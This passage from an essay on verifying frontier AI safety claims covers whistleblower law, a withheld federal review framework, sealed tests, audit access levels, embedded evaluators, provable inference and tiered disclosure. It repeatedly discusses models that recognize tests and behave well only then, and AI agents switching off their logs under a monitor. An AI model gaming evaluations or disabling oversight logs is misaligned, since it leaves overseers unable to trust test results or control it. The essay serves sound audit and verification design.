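SB 53 partly fills this gap. According to the text in AGORA, a developer may not use a contract or a threat to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would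 have done the same without the report.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any who are accused of wrongdoing.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who finds that a model has passed a dangerous threshold would qualify, but an engineer who overhears the result while fixing a server might not. Other California law protects that engineer when reporting a suspected legal violation, but not necessarily when reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, the kind of disclosure that first revealed to the public that Theranos's machines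 did not work as claimed.

The EU protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act. The directive allows employees to go public in some circumstances, such as when officials have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. Employees who meet its conditions are not liable for revealing trade secrets.

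### The federal framework that nobody can read

The US government has also withheld its rules for reviewing new models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a framework in which a classified benchmarking process identifies "covered frontier models" and federal agencies review them before release, according to a court declaration filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026). The White House calls the framework voluntary and said it was finished by August 1, but described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy requested the documents that month and sued on September 1. The group's Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that advanced models should undergo rigorous testing, but that the public needs to know how the government decides which ones may be released.

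The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the office's grounds for withholding each record. The office invoked the exemption for confidential commercial information for 28 of them. Those 28 identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release, and the office said the names came from developers' confidential customer lists.

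The government used the commercial secrecy exemption to withhold the partners' names, but not to withhold the framework itself, a seven-page set of rules dated July 31. For the framework, it cited national security, a cybersecurity law, and the protection of internal deliberations and legal advice.

National security could justify keeping some of the rules secret. If the framework lists the exact hacking tasks that trigger a review, publishing them could show an adversary what the government fears and help a developer train a model to stay just below the threshold. But officials could probably disclose which kinds of risk they review, and whether a developer may release a model that fails, without publishing any test questions. Until they do, a customer who hears that a model went through federal review cannot tell whether it had to pass anything. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

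## Ways to check a claim without publishing the secret

A customer who hears only that a model went through a secret review learns almost nothing about the model. Publishing everything would let developers train future models on the test questions and let rivals copy the design. There are several options between these extremes, and each suits some claims better than others.

### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, the checker keeps the questions private and the developer keeps the model private. The checker sends the questions over the internet, as a customer would, and marks the answers. This shows how often the model fails on those questions without revealing its code, its training data or its weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers). Most of the expense is in writing good questions and running enough trials.

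The number of trials needed depends on how low a failure rate the checker wants to show. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A checker who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If 300 jars of hot sauce all pass, the limit is 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, and a single failure among them raises the limit to about 0.16%.

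Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could fail up to 100,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, which is practical only if a computer can mark the answers.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a checker writes 100 scenarios and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and places. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the 3,000 trials count as only 100, and the limit is 3%.

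The checker should set the number of trials and the pass mark in advance, as the Army did for the Wrights' flight trials, and limit retakes. If the pass mark is no failures in 3,000 trials, a model that fails once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 5% chance of passing. If its developer can retake the test with new questions each time, the model has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

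More trials do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes 99% of the scenarios and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of the 3,000 trials show how it behaves in real use, and 30 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The checker would still report a limit of 0.1%, because the results do not show which trials the model recognized.

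The limit also does not hold if the trials are unlike real use. Suppose a tenth of real use is tasks the model works on alone for hours, and it fails half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5%, even if it answered 3,000 short questions perfectly. Even with realistic trials, an average failure rate means little for a safeguard against misuse, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it.

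The test questions may also leak, since they pass through the developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its private test on Claude Fable 5 for this reason. A checker can use new questions each time, but this is expensive if experts have to write them.

### What queries alone can miss

While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The maker of TrueAllele used much the same argument to keep its DNA software closed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call Google's claim unsubstantiated and argue that auditors often need to see more. They distinguish four main levels of access:

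- With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and study the outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can examine the weights and internal calculations and can retrain the model.
- With outside-the-box access, they see material about the model's development and use, such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

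Black-box auditors can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box auditors can search for failures more directly. They can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to find prompts that produce harmful output. They can also retrain a model briefly to look for hidden abilities. A model that refuses every question about a dangerous virus may lack the information, or may contain it but have been trained to refuse. If the model answers correctly after brief retraining on unrelated questions, it already contained the information. The difference matters if someone might steal the weights and remove the refusals.

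*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. The paper says this access reveals less than other levels of access, works on any kind of model, and lets auditors easily repeat queries or invent new ones. It also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for a simple program that scores job applications, but it is no longer safe to assume for a model that may recognize a test and behave differently.

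Casper and colleagues conclude that to interpret an audit, readers need to know what access the auditors had. A finding of no dangerous abilities is much stronger evidence from a team that retrained the model than from a team that could only ask it questions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Confidential inspection can provide the deeper levels of access. In one version, a company puts its code or data on an isolated computer in a secure room. Evaluators bring their own analysis programs, and the company checks what they take out. Casper and colleagues also suggest software that would let auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. They would back this with legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. Court-ordered reviews of the code in breath testers and DNA analysis software have relied on similar duties.

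A secure room works well for a fixed body of material, but less well for a question such as how closely a company supervises its own AI agents, because evaluators have to interview staff and follow up on what they hear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organization GovAI in September 2026, recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. GovAI argues that this can also be more secure, presumably because evaluators can use the company's systems instead of taking material away.

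AI companies have started working with outside assessors. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

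Companies have to trust evaluators to keep their secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal code name, and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. New staff practice responding to awkward questions, because even a denial can reveal confidential information. If an employee says that METR has no access to one company's new model but declines to comment on another's, the listener can guess that METR has access to the second. METR also warns staff about meeting titles that appear on room-booking screens and about betting on prediction markets.

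Hackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses. Developers therefore have some reason to limit how many outside organizations hold their secrets.

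Rules on conflicts of interest are harder to write than rules on confidentiality. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. This is easy to check, but it does not cover friendships or the hope of a job. A workable rule might require evaluators to disclose such ties and any job discussions, and to leave the assessment if the conflict is serious.

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at will. A bank cannot remove its supervisor for requesting an unwelcome document. Governments could close much of this gap by legally requiring access, as the EU has done for its own officials and the experts they appoint.

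Evaluators also need specific claims to check. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Cotra doubts that the field is ready, because companies rarely make such claims in a standard form and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Both points seem right, but evaluators can start by asking for a claim precise enough to test. "Our monitoring is robust" is too vague. If the company says that its monitor catches at least 95% of attempts by AI agents to switch off their logs, evaluators can stage 100 attempts and count how many it misses.

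### Proving which model answered

An inspection covers only the model that evaluators saw, and customers may receive a different one. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest hosting service could save money by replacing a large model with a weaker one. According to a report on the *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and is commercially useful. With such proof, an auditor could tell whether test results still apply.

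Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic built a prototype, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It works as follows:

1. The provider calculates a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that would change if any of the weights changed, and publishes it.
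2. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer.
3. The provider's computer produces a proof that the fingerprinted weights, given that prompt, produced that answer.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint without ever receiving the weights.

A checker can verify a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. In simplified form, the provider writes out every step of the calculation and encodes the list so that one false step would corrupt a large share of the encoded version. The checker then needs to check only a few random places. If cheating would corrupt at least half of the places, the chance that 40 random checks would all miss it is at most 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. A scrambling formula called a hash function chooses the places, so the provider cannot steer the checker away from the corrupted ones. Random numbers mixed into the list keep the checked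 places from revealing the model's weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Calculating the fingerprint took about 39 minutes and has to be done only once per model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A single high-end graphics processor (GPU) could then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Its proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), which notes that the two tests used different hardware and setups.

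Producing one of these proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). A provider could reduce the total by proving only a random sample of answers after sending them, as long as someone else chose the sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the GPU time. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of those answers, and the chance that it would contain none is about 1 in 23,000.

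*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve cannot yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out most long documents and tasks for AI agents. The start-up Attestable reports a limit of 16,000 tokens for its own system, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Users also have to trust the software. Anthropic's team used a proof-checking program to verify FlashProve's main security guarantees, but according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the verified design and the running code all match.

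*TOPLOC*, which requires less computation, records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Another provider can check them with a fraction of the original computation, but it needs its own copy of the model. The method therefore suits cases where the model is public or an evaluator already holds the weights in confidence.

Such a proof shows which computation ran, but not that the model is safe, that its training data was lawful or that anyone tested it well. If evaluators asked poor questions, or the model detected the test, even a perfect proof would confirm only that customers were getting the same poorly tested model. The fingerprint may also omit filters and hidden instructions that change what customers see.

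The proof would still settle some disputes. Outsiders could check whether the model a developer tested on Arena is the one it released by using a published fingerprint and proofs from both versions, instead of relying on the developer's written statement.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of their memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. Researchers have built prototype AI audits that use such chips.

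For a sealed test, the developer would load its encrypted model and the checker would load its encrypted questions. Both sides would inspect the testing program beforehand and use the attestation to confirm that the chip was running that program. The program would then release only the score. The developer would not see the questions, which could address the ARC Prize Foundation's objection, and the checker would not see the model's weights.

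Running the check on secure hardware usually slows a model much less than a cryptographic proof does, but it requires trust in the chip's maker. Chip makers also generally do not promise to stop an attacker who has sophisticated equipment and physical access to the machine, which is a serious weakness if the machine sits in the developer's own data center. A neutral site would help, but the developer would have to send its most valuable secret there in encrypted form. The program's output also needs limits, because a dishonest checker could write a test that leaks pieces of the model through its results.

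### Telling officials more than the public

Whatever method produces the evidence, someone has to decide who may read it. Under tiered disclosure, a regulator gets the full evidence, and the public gets a summary and a statement of what is missing and whether it mattered. There can be levels in between. METR has suggested sharing information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR also warned that disclosure duties could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. Requiring developers to run particular tests and disclose the results would make that harder.

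A reviewer's statement about missing material can take only a few lines. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed no conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

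A veto is more dangerous than a redaction, because readers can notice a gap in a report but not a report that never appears. The Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis under the terms Anthropic announced in October.

California's SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions, but not to say whether their conclusions depend on the redacted material. A company could therefore give the same explanation, that the material was commercially sensitive, for removing a minor cost figure or its most important evidence. METR was free to tell readers whether its November findings depended on redacted material, and regulators could require the same statement from every developer and evaluator. METR found that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret,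 so the statement sometimes has to be vague about what was removed, but it can still make clear how important the material was.

Companies can also make figures less exact instead of removing them. If the public needs to know whether AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, the company could publish a range of 1.5 to 2.5 times the previous speed, along with the probability that the true figure exceeds two. The public would get most of the information it needs, and competitors would not learn which methods had worked.

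Tiered disclosure fails if officials have the evidence but cannot use it. The FDA was skeptical of Roche's larger claims for Tamiflu, yet other agencies kept repeating them. Officials who receive full reports on AI models therefore need the power to publicly correct misleading summaries, even when they cannot publish the evidence.

### Matching the method to the claim

| Claim | Most suitable check | What remains uncertain |
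|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | Sealed test | Whether the test resembles real work |
| A model rarely fails | Large sealed test, followed by outcome data | Failures that nobody notices or records |
| A safeguard stops misuse | Attacks by evaluators with white-box access | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Customers get the model that evaluators tested | Cryptographic proof or secure hardware | Filters and instructions outside the proof |
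| The training data left out certain material | Inspection of the data in a secure room | Whether the company showed all of it |
| AI has doubled the speed of a company's research | Evaluators inside the company, with tiered disclosure | How to interpret mixed evidence |

Many claims need more than one check. Suppose a developer says the model it sells carries out fewer than one in 1,000 harmful instructions hidden in the web pages it reads. A checker could run 3,000 trials inside secure hardware, so the developer never saw the pages. Evaluators with white-box access could look for signs that the model had recognized the trials as a test. To show that it was still selling the tested model, the developer could then publish the model's fingerprint and prove that a random sample of its answers to customers came from that model.

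The public report would need to give the number of trials and failures, the kinds of web pages in the test and the evaluators' level of access. It could leave out the pages themselves, the model's weights and the training method. If the evaluators found that the model usually recognized the trials as tests, the report would have to include that finding next to the failure rate.
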